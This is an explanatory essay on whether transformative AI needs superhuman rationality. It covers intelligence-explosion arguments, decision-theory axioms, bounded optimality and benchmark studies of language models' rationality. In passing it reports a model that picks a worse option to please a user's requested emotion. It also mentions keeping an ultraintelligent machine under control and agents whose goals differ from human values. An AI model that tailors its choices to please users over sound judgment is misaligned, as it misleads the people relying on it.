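# Does transformative AI require superhuman rationality?

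## The question and the terms it depends on

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Philosophers and psychologists use "rationality" to mean forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals given those beliefs. People who study the future of AI disagree about how the two are related. In some accounts, the transformation comes mainly from a machine that reasons and decides far better than any person or institution. In others, the machines think roughly as well as people do, and the transformation comes from their number, speed and low cost.

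Part of the disagreement is about words. Writers often use "intelligence", "rationality" and "capability" (what a system can get done, however well or badly it reasons) interchangeably, but an argument that works for one can fail for another.

### Transformative AI and the intelligence explosion

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He then gave a more detailed version, under which any of these would probably count:

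- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or over half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people;
- a technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and becomes the main driver of such a transition.

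Karnofsky says that the definition, which concerns results, leaves open many comparisons between AI systems and human minds, and that a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously and still be poor at most other things. Karnofsky contrasts transformative AI with superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. If "transformative" meant "superintelligent", transformative AI would require superhuman thinking by definition.

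Defining AI by its impact makes the definition vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several definitions and concludes that it is still far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, unless they already know the organisation's work. So anyone arguing about what transformative AI requires should specify the change they mean, such as economic growth at some multiple of the present rate or the automation of most paid work.

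An intelligence explosion is a narrower concept: a period in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, so that progress accelerates. This feedback loop defines it, regardless of the size of its effect on the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguishes it from a general economic speedup. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains and so turn capital directly into skilled labour. The world economy in that model doubles in a matter of months. Yet the model contains no agent smarter than existing humans and does not address whether such an agent could invent a still smarter one. An economy like Hanson's would be transformed without an intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's sense. Conversely, AI systems could conceivably improve quickly inside a few laboratories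 while the world outside took decades to make use of them.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In an early sketch, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then one with that of a baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science at that point. The version usually cited now is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), and runs as follows.

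1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. There would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
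5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 1 to 3 are nearly true by definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which requires each generation to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first and decades for each of the others, and he makes all three conditional on the absence of "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban. The last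 premise uses Good's reasoning and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

Chalmers lists several ways in which the thesis could be false. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5%. The gains would then continue indefinitely but compound to only about 21%, too little for an intelligence explosion. He also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence, because almost any scale on which it succeeds can be rescaled, perhaps logarithmically, so that it fails.

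Good's argument is about intellectual ability and does not mention rationality. In a passage that organism.earth reprints in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he rates machines above people in the speed and accuracy of routine calculation, but below them in imagination. An ultraintelligent machine as he defines it would also be superhumanly rational, because "all intellectual activities" includes weighing evidence and making decisions. But his inference uses only the machine's ability to design machines, so it would hold equally for a machine that was brilliant at design but made bad decisions about everything else.

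Chalmers also removes intelligence from the argument. He says it requires only a capacity G that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will explode unless something prevents it, and so will any other capacity H that correlates with G. His example of G is programming ability. He allows that the process could begin with a system well below the human level overall, so long as it could improve itself, though he does not think it obvious that such systems exist. Whether a given H correlates with G has to be settled case by case. Chalmers suspects that intelligence, on some ways of measuring it, would correlate well with a capacity to calculate and less well with a capacity for wisdom. An explosion in programming ability might therefore not bring an equal improvement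 in the quality of a system's decisions.

### Three claims that often run together

Superhuman rationality is rationality well above that of the best human individuals and groups, by some stated measure. People who link it to rapid change may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that superhuman rationality is sufficient for transformative AI, so that rapid change follows once a system reasons and decides far better than people. Another is that it is necessary, so that rapid change will not come until such a system exists. These claims are independent. A superb reasoner in a world that still changes slowly, say because its new drugs must go through years of clinical trials, would refute the sufficiency claim but not the necessity claim. The necessity claim would be refuted by a world that changes fast through the work of systems no more rational than people. Hanson's economy of emulated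 brains would be such a world, if his model is right, but it doesn't show what a superb reasoner could do alone.

A person can consistently accept either claim, both, or neither. But readers often mistake an argument that superhuman rationality is sufficient for an argument that it is necessary. For example, a writer vividly shows how a vastly superior mind would transform the world, and readers conclude that only such a mind could.

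The third claim is that predictions of an intelligence explosion assume highly rational systems, whether or not the forecasters say so. Yudkowsky does say so, writing that an approximately rational agency will consider several ways to improve itself, buy resources where they are cheapest and invest where it expects the highest return. He proposes first asking how fast such an agency could improve if it tried to do so as fast as possible. This simplification deliberately sets aside what the system wants and whether anybody is policing it. Still, a growth rate derived for an agency that always invests where returns are highest may be too high for one that spends its computing power on a popular approach that doesn't work. How much this matters depends on the model of the feedback loop.

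### Rationality and intelligence

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of rationality, and psychologists have adopted the distinction. Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* defines epistemic rationality as holding beliefs that are commensurate with the available evidence, and instrumental rationality as taking the appropriate action given one's goals and beliefs. A smoker who knows the harm cigarettes do and wants above all to live long, but keeps smoking, has an epistemically rational belief but acts in an instrumentally irrational way. A gambler who is convinced without evidence that red is due, and bets on red, is epistemically irrational, though his bet is sensible given what he believes.

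Whether a decision is instrumentally rational depends on whose goals it is judged against. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that a decision can be good for a person but bad for the person's group, so whether it counts as optimal depends on the evaluator's perspective. Similarly, an AI system working in a company may follow its instructions very well but serve its owner's interests badly.

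The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent much of his career arguing that intelligence and rationality are less closely connected than they seem. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he introduces the word "dysrationalia", modeled on "dyslexia", for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. He explains it by dividing the mind into three parts, an approach he describes in Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009). The autonomous mind carries out fast, automatic responses. The algorithmic mind can hold a hypothetical situation apart from reality and work through it, which is roughly what intelligence tests measure. The reflective mind detects when an automatic response should be interrupted so that the situation can be worked through. Someone with a powerful algorithmic mind who seldom uses it will score well on intelligence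 tests but still make elementary mistakes.

A familiar puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Almost any adult can do this arithmetic, and those who get the answer wrong mostly fail to notice that they need to do it.

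The evidence that rationality is separate from intelligence comes partly from the content of tests and partly from correlations. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* observes that psychologists have devised many tasks for measuring rational thought but that common IQ tests include none of them, even though many conceptions of intelligence define it as adaptive decision-making. Stanovich et al. (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, discuss the tendency to criticise experimental results more harshly when they go against one's own opinion. In one study, the size of this bias did not correlate with verbal ability.

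Intelligence and rationality are separate only to a degree. Myside bias is among the clearest cases of separation, but on other reasoning tasks more intelligent people do make fewer errors. These findings also all come from humans, whose minds share one basic design, and Chalmers warns that correlations between abilities within our species need not hold across artificial systems. The correlations could be stronger or weaker there. The psychology does establish that a mind can be very intelligent without being equally rational, so we can't simply infer one from the other.

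### Consistent choice: expected utility and the money pump

Calling a system more rational than people requires a standard. The strictest one in common use is the theory of expected utility. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace its formal version to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947. The theory concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern require an agent's preferences to satisfy four axioms.

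- Completeness: of any two lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
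- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A, for every C and every p above 0.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if it attached a number, a utility u(x), to every outcome x and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility:

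EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 0 to $0, 7 to $50 and 10 to $100. A coin toss that pays either $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, so it is rational for this person to take a guaranteed $50 instead.

The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the exchange. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers C in return for A and a dollar, and the agent accepts because it prefers C to A. For the same reason, it then pays a dollar to trade C for B, and another to trade B for A. It now has A again, but only $97. Its preferences allow it to repeat the cycle, and after 33 rounds it has one dollar left, even though it preferred every trade it made.

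The money-pump argument for transitivity is persuasive, though it has gaps. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence of trades could refuse the first one and keep both its money and its circular preferences. Philosophers who defend transitivity have replied with more elaborate money pumps that also exploit agents with foresight. The case for completeness is weaker, because an agent that cannot compare two options can avoid exploitation by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. Some writers also argue that pressures of this sort will drive advanced AI systems to satisfy the axioms, a prediction that needs separate evidence.

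The axioms are also easier to satisfy than they may sound. They restrict the pattern of an agent's choices but not its goals. A trivial program that ranks every lottery by the expected number of bottle tops it yields, and picks the highest, meets all four. No trader could use it as a money pump, but no one would call it a formidable thinker. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version also takes the probabilities as given, so an agent can satisfy the axioms even if its beliefs are wrong.

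### Limited thinkers: satisficing and bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. The agent need not be omniscient, because it calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, but it must calculate instantly. Because computing takes time, they conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist for any non-trivial environment.

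The economist Herbert Simon argued that a theory of how people and firms make decisions should start from their limited time and limited powers of deliberation. He called the subject bounded rationality. The decision method he studied most was satisficing, in which one sets an "aspiration level" and takes the first option that reaches it. For example, someone selling a house decides to accept any offer over $300,000, turns down $280,000, and then takes $310,000. A $340,000 offer might have arrived a month later, but waiting has a cost, and the seller can't know that the offer would come. Russell and Subramanian grant that Simon's results describe many real decision-makers well, but object that he offered no general account of what an agent with limited powers *ought* to do.

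Bounded rationality matters especially for machines that modify themselves. Das (2022), in *Rationality in current era*, a survey of recent work, reports an earlier finding that self-modification does no harm to a perfectly rational agent, and later work showing that this does not hold for boundedly rational agents. The later work considers agents that fail to choose the best action, have goals that differ from human values, perceive their environment inaccurately, or discount the future wrongly. When such agents modify themselves to perform better, their performance can instead decline exponentially. These results concern idealised agents, and testing during real AI development would catch many bad changes. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a system able to rewrite itself will improve by doing so.

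The obvious proposal is that a limited agent should take its thinking time into account and choose the best combination of thinking and acting. I. J. Good made it six years after his paper on ultraintelligent machines. He called it "type II" rationality and defined it as maximising expected utility while taking deliberation costs into account. His earlier argument for an intelligence explosion had not used a worked-out notion of rationality for limited thinkers. Russell and Subramanian object that working out how long to think about a decision also takes thought, is often harder than the original problem, and uses up the time it is supposed to save.

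They escape by moving the choice to an earlier point. Instead of asking which action is best, or which train of thought, they ask which program is best for the machine in question. The definition of bounded optimality builds up in stages. Take a machine M. Let L_M be the set of all programs that M can run. Let **E** be the set of environments the machine may find itself in, each with a probability. Run a program l on M in one of these environments and a certain history unfolds, to which the designer gives a score. V(l, M, **E**) is the average of that score over the environments, weighted by their probabilities. The bounded-optimal program is then

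l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all l in L_M

or, in words, the program with the highest expected score among those the machine can actually run. Some program always meets this standard when the set of programs is finite, which cannot be said of perfect rationality. Chess makes the contrast plain. A program that searches the game to the end will find the right move in every position and will lose on time in nearly every game. On a computer with eight megabytes of memory the number of possible programs is astronomical but finite, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which. Nor need it be pretty: they agree with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who took a philosophy department's PhD admissions as his example, that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

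They can identify the best program in simple cases. Suppose the machine has a stock of decision rules, each with a quality q (the reward its recommendation earns) and a running time t, and each second of delay reduces the reward by c. They prove that the best program is then the single rule with the largest value of q − ct.

Suppose a quick rule of thumb earns 80 points and takes one second, a full calculation earns 100 points and takes 30 seconds, and each second subtracts 1 point. Then suppose the same two programs run on a machine ten times as fast.

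| Program | Reward | Time on the original machine | Net result | Time on the faster machine | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick rule | 80 | 1 second | 79 | 0.1 seconds | 79.9 |
| Full calculation | 100 | 30 seconds | 70 | 3 seconds | 97 |

On the original machine the rule of thumb wins by 79 to 70, so an agent that stopped to calculate would be making a mistake. On the faster machine the calculation wins by 97 to 79.9. The agent follows the same principle in both cases, picking the program with the highest reward net of time. An observer who saw only the choices would conclude that the agent had become more rational, since it used to settle for a rough answer and now finds the exact one. The switch does not require a tenfold gain in speed, because the two programs draw level on a machine about 1.45 times as fast as the original.

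The example assumes that the loss from each second of delay stays the same. In a contest with rivals who have bought the same hardware, that loss may be ten times as large. The calculation then nets 70 (100 minus 30) and the rule of thumb nets 79 (80 minus 1), so the agent goes back to the rule. Faster machines lead to more careful decisions only to the extent that the world around them does not speed up in proportion.

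Uncertainty about the deadline changes the best program again. In another of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The agent has rules of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take two, five and seven seconds, and when the deadline arrives it acts on the best recommendation it has. Running the three in that order has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the best rule has an expected value of 0.21, which is 0.7 times the 30% chance of finishing in time. Here the agent does better if it gets a crude answer quickly and improves on it while it can, as people often do.

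Cognitive scientists have since applied the same reasoning to the human mind under the name of resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths did most to develop. The researcher starts with a problem that some mental faculty has to solve, makes assumptions about which operations the mind can perform and how much time and effort they take, and derives the strategy that best balances accuracy against time and effort. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions where the two disagree. Some well-known biases can be efficient by this standard. For example, people who estimate a quantity by adjusting from an arbitrary number tend to stop too close to it, but stopping early can be efficient if each adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before. Critics reply that researchers with enough freedom in choosing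 how much time and effort to assume can make almost any behaviour look optimal, and the method does need independent evidence for those assumptions to be convincing.

Bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis both measure an agent against its own limits. By this standard, a thermostat may be optimal because it runs the best program its circuit can hold. A person may make the best use of a human brain and still do worse than a machine that wastes most of its computing power. "Superhuman" therefore has to mean doing better than people on a measure that is the same for both, not coming closer to the best possible use of one's own hardware.

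### Ways of exceeding people

There are several such yardsticks, and a system that is ahead on one may be level or behind on another.

Calibration is a measure of epistemic rationality. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A system could easily be better calibrated than people, who tend to be overconfident, but calibration alone is of little use. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster must also give high probabilities to the days when it rains and low ones to the rest.

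Consistency is part of instrumental rationality. People's choices change with the wording of a question. For example, many find a treatment more attractive when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. By the axioms of expected utility, a system would be more rational than people if it gave the same answer both times, kept its preferences in one order and never paid for a series of trades that left it where it started. The bottle-top program is already more rational than people in this sense.

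Judgement is skill at open-ended decisions, such as which problem to work on or when to change course. Researchers call it taste when it concerns choosing experiments and directions that turn out to be productive. The axioms don't supply judgement, because they cover only how to choose once the options and probabilities are given, and a scientist's hardest decisions often concern which options to consider and what probabilities to assign. If two laboratories have equally able staff and equal budgets, but one chooses projects that succeed one time in five and the other one time in ten, the first gets twice the results from the same work. Judgement is the hardest of these qualities to measure, because it may take years to learn whether a choice of direction was good, and luck plays a large part in the outcome.

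A copy of an ordinary analyst that ran a thousand times as fast would do nearly three years of thinking in a day, but each step would be ordinary. Chalmers stipulates that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence, and he treats a "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. In the standard illustration, designers' computing speed doubles after two years of work. Working twice as fast, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. If nothing interfered, the infinite series would finish within four years without any of them having better ideas than before, though Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would interfere. Yet the agent with the quick rule and the full calculation did choose better once its machine was faster. Whether the analyst's copy is superhumanly rational therefore depends on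 the terms of the comparison, since it would usually do better than the analyst by the same deadline but only equally well in the same number of steps.

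## How rational current AI systems are

Researchers have tested rationality most in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text, and its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some newer ones, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Recent models score above the average person on many psychological tests of rationality, and models choose more consistently when they reason first. But many of these tests measure something other than rationality, and few of the studies include the strongest systems of 2026.

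### Psychological tests

In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models from 2022 to 2024 questionnaires, puzzles and games from psychology, cognitive science, decision-making, economics, game theory and research on groups. The models ranged in size from ChatGLM2, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), to OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers estimate has about 1.8 trillion. They scored each result from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational) and compared it with published results for people. Larger models generally scored higher.

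They also gave the cognitive science tests to some newer models, including two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. These are some of the scores:

| Test | People | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card selection, abstract rules | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Card selection, social rules | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
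| Deductive reasoning | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Causal reasoning | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Resisting the illusion of control | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overall, cognitive science | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

All three models solved every puzzle in the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes problems like the bat and the ball. In the card-selection problem, one has to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. People do better when the rule is a familiar social one, such as a minimum drinking age, than when it is abstract. GPT-4o showed the same weakness more strongly, while both reasoning models got everything right.

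Reasoning did not always help. DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, scored slightly higher overall (0.79) than R1, and Zhou and colleagues observed that reasoning models sometimes overthink. Both o1 and R1 did badly, scoring 0, on the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events. But this test may consist of only two questions, since every model in the comparison scored exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 on it.

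In the games, most models did worse than people. Only text-bison, an older Google model, had a higher average than people, at 0.78 against 0.72. ChatGLM2 scored 0.36.

Many of the prompts instructed the model to play a person. The questionnaires opened with "Please act like a participant in this survey", and the game prompts instructed it to act as a human player facing another human. A model that makes a typical human mistake under these prompts may simply be following instructions. Role-play also seems to affect how consistently models choose. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made a model's choices between goods substantially less consistent.

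Role-play can't excuse every mistake, though. In one of the games, two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closer to two-thirds of the average. With only two players, the lower number always wins because the target lies below the midpoint between them, so zero never does worse than any other choice. The prompt told the model to maximise its own earnings, so a model that picked 30 because it was imitating a human player would still be failing at that goal.

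Several of the scales rely on the model's own description of how it thinks. One counts agreement with statements such as "I frequently examine my feelings" as a sign of rationality. Every model described its decision-making as more rational than people describe theirs. Such self-reports are weak evidence even from people, and weaker from a system that has learned from text what a thoughtful person would answer.

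The treatment of risk is a more basic problem. Zhou and colleagues count a lower willingness to take risks as more rational, but under expected utility theory a cautious agent and a bold one can both satisfy all four axioms. Another task in the same set instead penalises a model for being too averse to losses when it is offered a coin toss that wins $80 or loses $50. Similarly, a general inclination to cooperate lowers a model's score in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and raises it in the indefinitely repeated version. Each scoring rule makes sense for its own game, but an average over all of them is hard to interpret.

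Models may also have seen the puzzles in training. To check this, Zhou and colleagues changed names and numbers in three of the tests. In one puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covered half the lake. They changed 48 to 24, which changed the answer from 47 to 23. GPT-4o scored 0.882 on the three tests both before and after the changes, and most other models' scores changed little. These models therefore weren't just repeating a memorised 47, but they may have learned the trick from hundreds of discussions of the same puzzle. A better check would use problems with an unfamiliar trap.

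### Consistency of choices and beliefs

The axioms of expected utility can be used to measure a model's rationality without comparing it to people. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) scored models by the share of their decisions that satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across model families and sizes, models satisfied the axioms more often with reasoning switched on. Without reasoning, they often failed even basic requirements, and the paper concludes that using non-reasoning models in economic or game-theoretic settings makes little sense.

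They then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. They repeatedly offered it a choice between a guaranteed sum and a chance of a larger one, for example $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which pays $10 on average. The model switched to the gamble almost exactly at the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the guaranteed sum. It also took stated probabilities nearly at face value and showed little sign of the usual human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

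Tak and colleagues say expected utility theory prescribes this, which is too strong, because utility need not rise in proportion to money. A cautious model that always took the $5 could be just as rational. The finding does show that Qwen3-4B was consistent and treated money the way a textbook trader with a large bankroll would.

The model was less consistent elsewhere. Given a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and another with unknown odds, it nearly always chose the known one. Many people do the same, and economists call it ambiguity aversion. A single such choice doesn't conflict with expected utility theory, because the model might believe that the unknown bet has less than a 50% chance of winning. The conflict arises if the model still avoids the unknown bet when the winning and losing outcomes are swapped, because it can't consistently believe that both outcomes have less than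 a 50% chance. Andrews notes that some decision theorists still regard ambiguity aversion as reasonable.

Qwen3-4B also had a reversed endowment effect. People usually demand more to give up a mug than they would pay to get it, but the model put a higher price on what it didn't own. A money pump exploits this kind of preference. If the model would sell a mug for $4 and then pay $6 to get it back, a trader could collect $2 a round for as long as the model kept to those prices.

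Telling the model to feel an emotion also changed its choices. When told to feel mild fear, it never gambled, whatever the odds. When told to feel anger, it gambled even when the average payoff was worse than the guaranteed sum. Yet compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so the prompts mostly replaced one set of preferences with another. Some of this change came from the model following instructions. In one example from Tak and colleagues, the model works out that the gamble is better but turns it down because the user wants it to show fear, as an agent with the goal of pleasing its user would. Even so, one can't assign a model a single set of preferences without specifying the prompt.

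As AI models improve, their preferences and beliefs may change in different ways. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave prominent models many experiments that economists and psychologists designed to document human biases. On tasks about preferences, the answers became more like people's as the models became larger or more advanced. On tasks about beliefs, advanced large models frequently gave the rational answer. Asking the models to decide rationally reduced the biases.

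One plausible explanation is that developers can reward correct answers to questions about probability during training, but a question about how much risk to accept has no correct answer, so the model imitates what people say. The result may be compatible with Qwen3-4B's expected-value calculations, because Bini and colleagues compare model sizes and versions, while Tak and colleagues compare reasoning with no reasoning, and these two changes could shift preferences in different directions.

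Another advantage of consistency tests, which Andrews sets out, is that they need no answer key. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. By those estimates, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets costs $1.10 and returns exactly $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists if and only if the stated probabilities could not all come from a single probability distribution.

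Andrews proposes asking a model for the probabilities of many related events and computing the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of tickets, which is 5 cents in the example. Because the theorem works in both directions, a model that scores zero passes every consistency test those answers allow. Its probabilities may still be badly wrong, and checking whether they are well calibrated requires comparing them with real outcomes. For example, a model that gave a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning in the Sahara would score zero.

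To test a model's choices between goods, the tester varies the prices and the budget and looks for contradictions. A model contradicts itself if it buys bundle A when it could have afforded B, and later buys B when A would have cost less. An index summarises these contradictions, and a score of 1 means there are none that matter. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 and did better than people in comparable studies. But the experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and contradictions are easier to find in more complex settings.

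Andrews runs no new tests on models, and the earlier results he collects are mixed. One group asked models for linked forecasts, such as the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite, and found substantial contradictions even in models that reasoned at length. More consistent forecasters were also more accurate. A second group found that larger models largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but a 2026 stress test still found a good deal of incoherence. A third group found that models apply Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) incorrectly, and that training them on the predictions of a Bayesian program improved them dramatically, including on new tasks. This last result suggests that at least some of these failures come from how developers have trained models so far, and that further training would reduce them.

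### Random and systematic mistakes

Two models can make equally large mistakes for different reasons. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 110, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both are off by 10 on every attempt, but the first has a consistent bias, while the second has none because its answers average 100.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this distinction to ask how AI systems fail. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times in most experiments and divide its error into two parts:

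error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the target, and variance how widely the answers scatter around that average. For the model that always says 110, bias² is 100 and variance is 0. For the other, bias² is 0 and variance is 100. The share of the error that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. (They use a version of the formula suited to multiple-choice questions.)

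They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Mistakes became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain this by itself, so they also compared attempts at the same question that ran longer than usual with those that ran shorter. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more random.

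As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their mistakes on easy questions became more systematic, while their mistakes on the hardest questions stayed as random as before or became more so, though this trend was noisy. A model can become more "incoherent" as it improves, even if its answers vary no more than before, because its systematic mistakes shrink first. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has a bias² of 10 and a variance of 40. The large model has half the total error, but its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 80% rather than 40%.

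Random mistakes are also easier to fix than consistent biases. Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer tends to cancel out random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) tests this method on a standard set of mathematics problems. Increasing the number of votes from 2 to 32 cut the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, from 45% to 21%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 9% to 4%. Voting helped much less on hard competition problems. The small models almost never find the right answer to these, so it can't become the most common one.

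"Incoherent" here means only that a model answers the same question differently on different occasions. An agent with circular preferences could make the same losing trades every time, so its behavior would have no variance even though it fails the axioms.

### Capability and rationality in the same model

The common claim that today's models are brilliant at mathematics and programming but irrational in their choices requires evidence of both in the same model. A strong result from a 2026 system and a poor one from a 2023 system show only that models have improved.

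Qian and He come closest to measuring rationality in current systems, since their tests include GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, both from 2026. They call their measure rational value risk. Let U be the value of an answer, from 0 to 1. The risk is

R = (average U of a perfectly rational reasoner) − (average U of the model)

A model may go wrong because it learned the wrong values, or because it has the right values but fails to produce the answers that serve them best. The second would be a failure of rationality.

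The difficulty lies in defining the perfectly rational reasoner. For mathematics and programming, Qian and He assume that it always answers correctly, so its average score is 1 and R is the tested model's share of wrong answers. By this measure, a child who has never learned algebra is irrational for failing an algebra exam. Even a bounded-optimal program, the best that its machine can run, might fail the exam. Open-ended conversation has no correct answers, so they use DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a stand-in for the rational reasoner and another DeepSeek model as the judge. When the models judged their own answers, the risk was usually smaller. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was −0.002 on one set of questions, which would make the model slightly more rational than the perfectly rational reasoner.

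The results are therefore best read as exam scores. On 60 competition problems from 2025, Qwen2.5-72B had a risk of 0.885, GPT-5.2 of 0.510, GPT-5.5 of 0.431 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash of 0.414. GPT-5.5 thus answered about 57% correctly, give or take 11 percentage points. But Qian and He list a limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) per answer for this experiment, and many competition problems need far more working than that. The best systems do much better with a less restrictive limit. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and the strongest systems have improved well beyond that since.

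AI coding agents can run and correct their own programs. Even Ben Recht, a sceptical computer scientist at Berkeley, writes in *The Rationality of the Language Machines* that they speed up code better than any automatic tuning tool he has tried.

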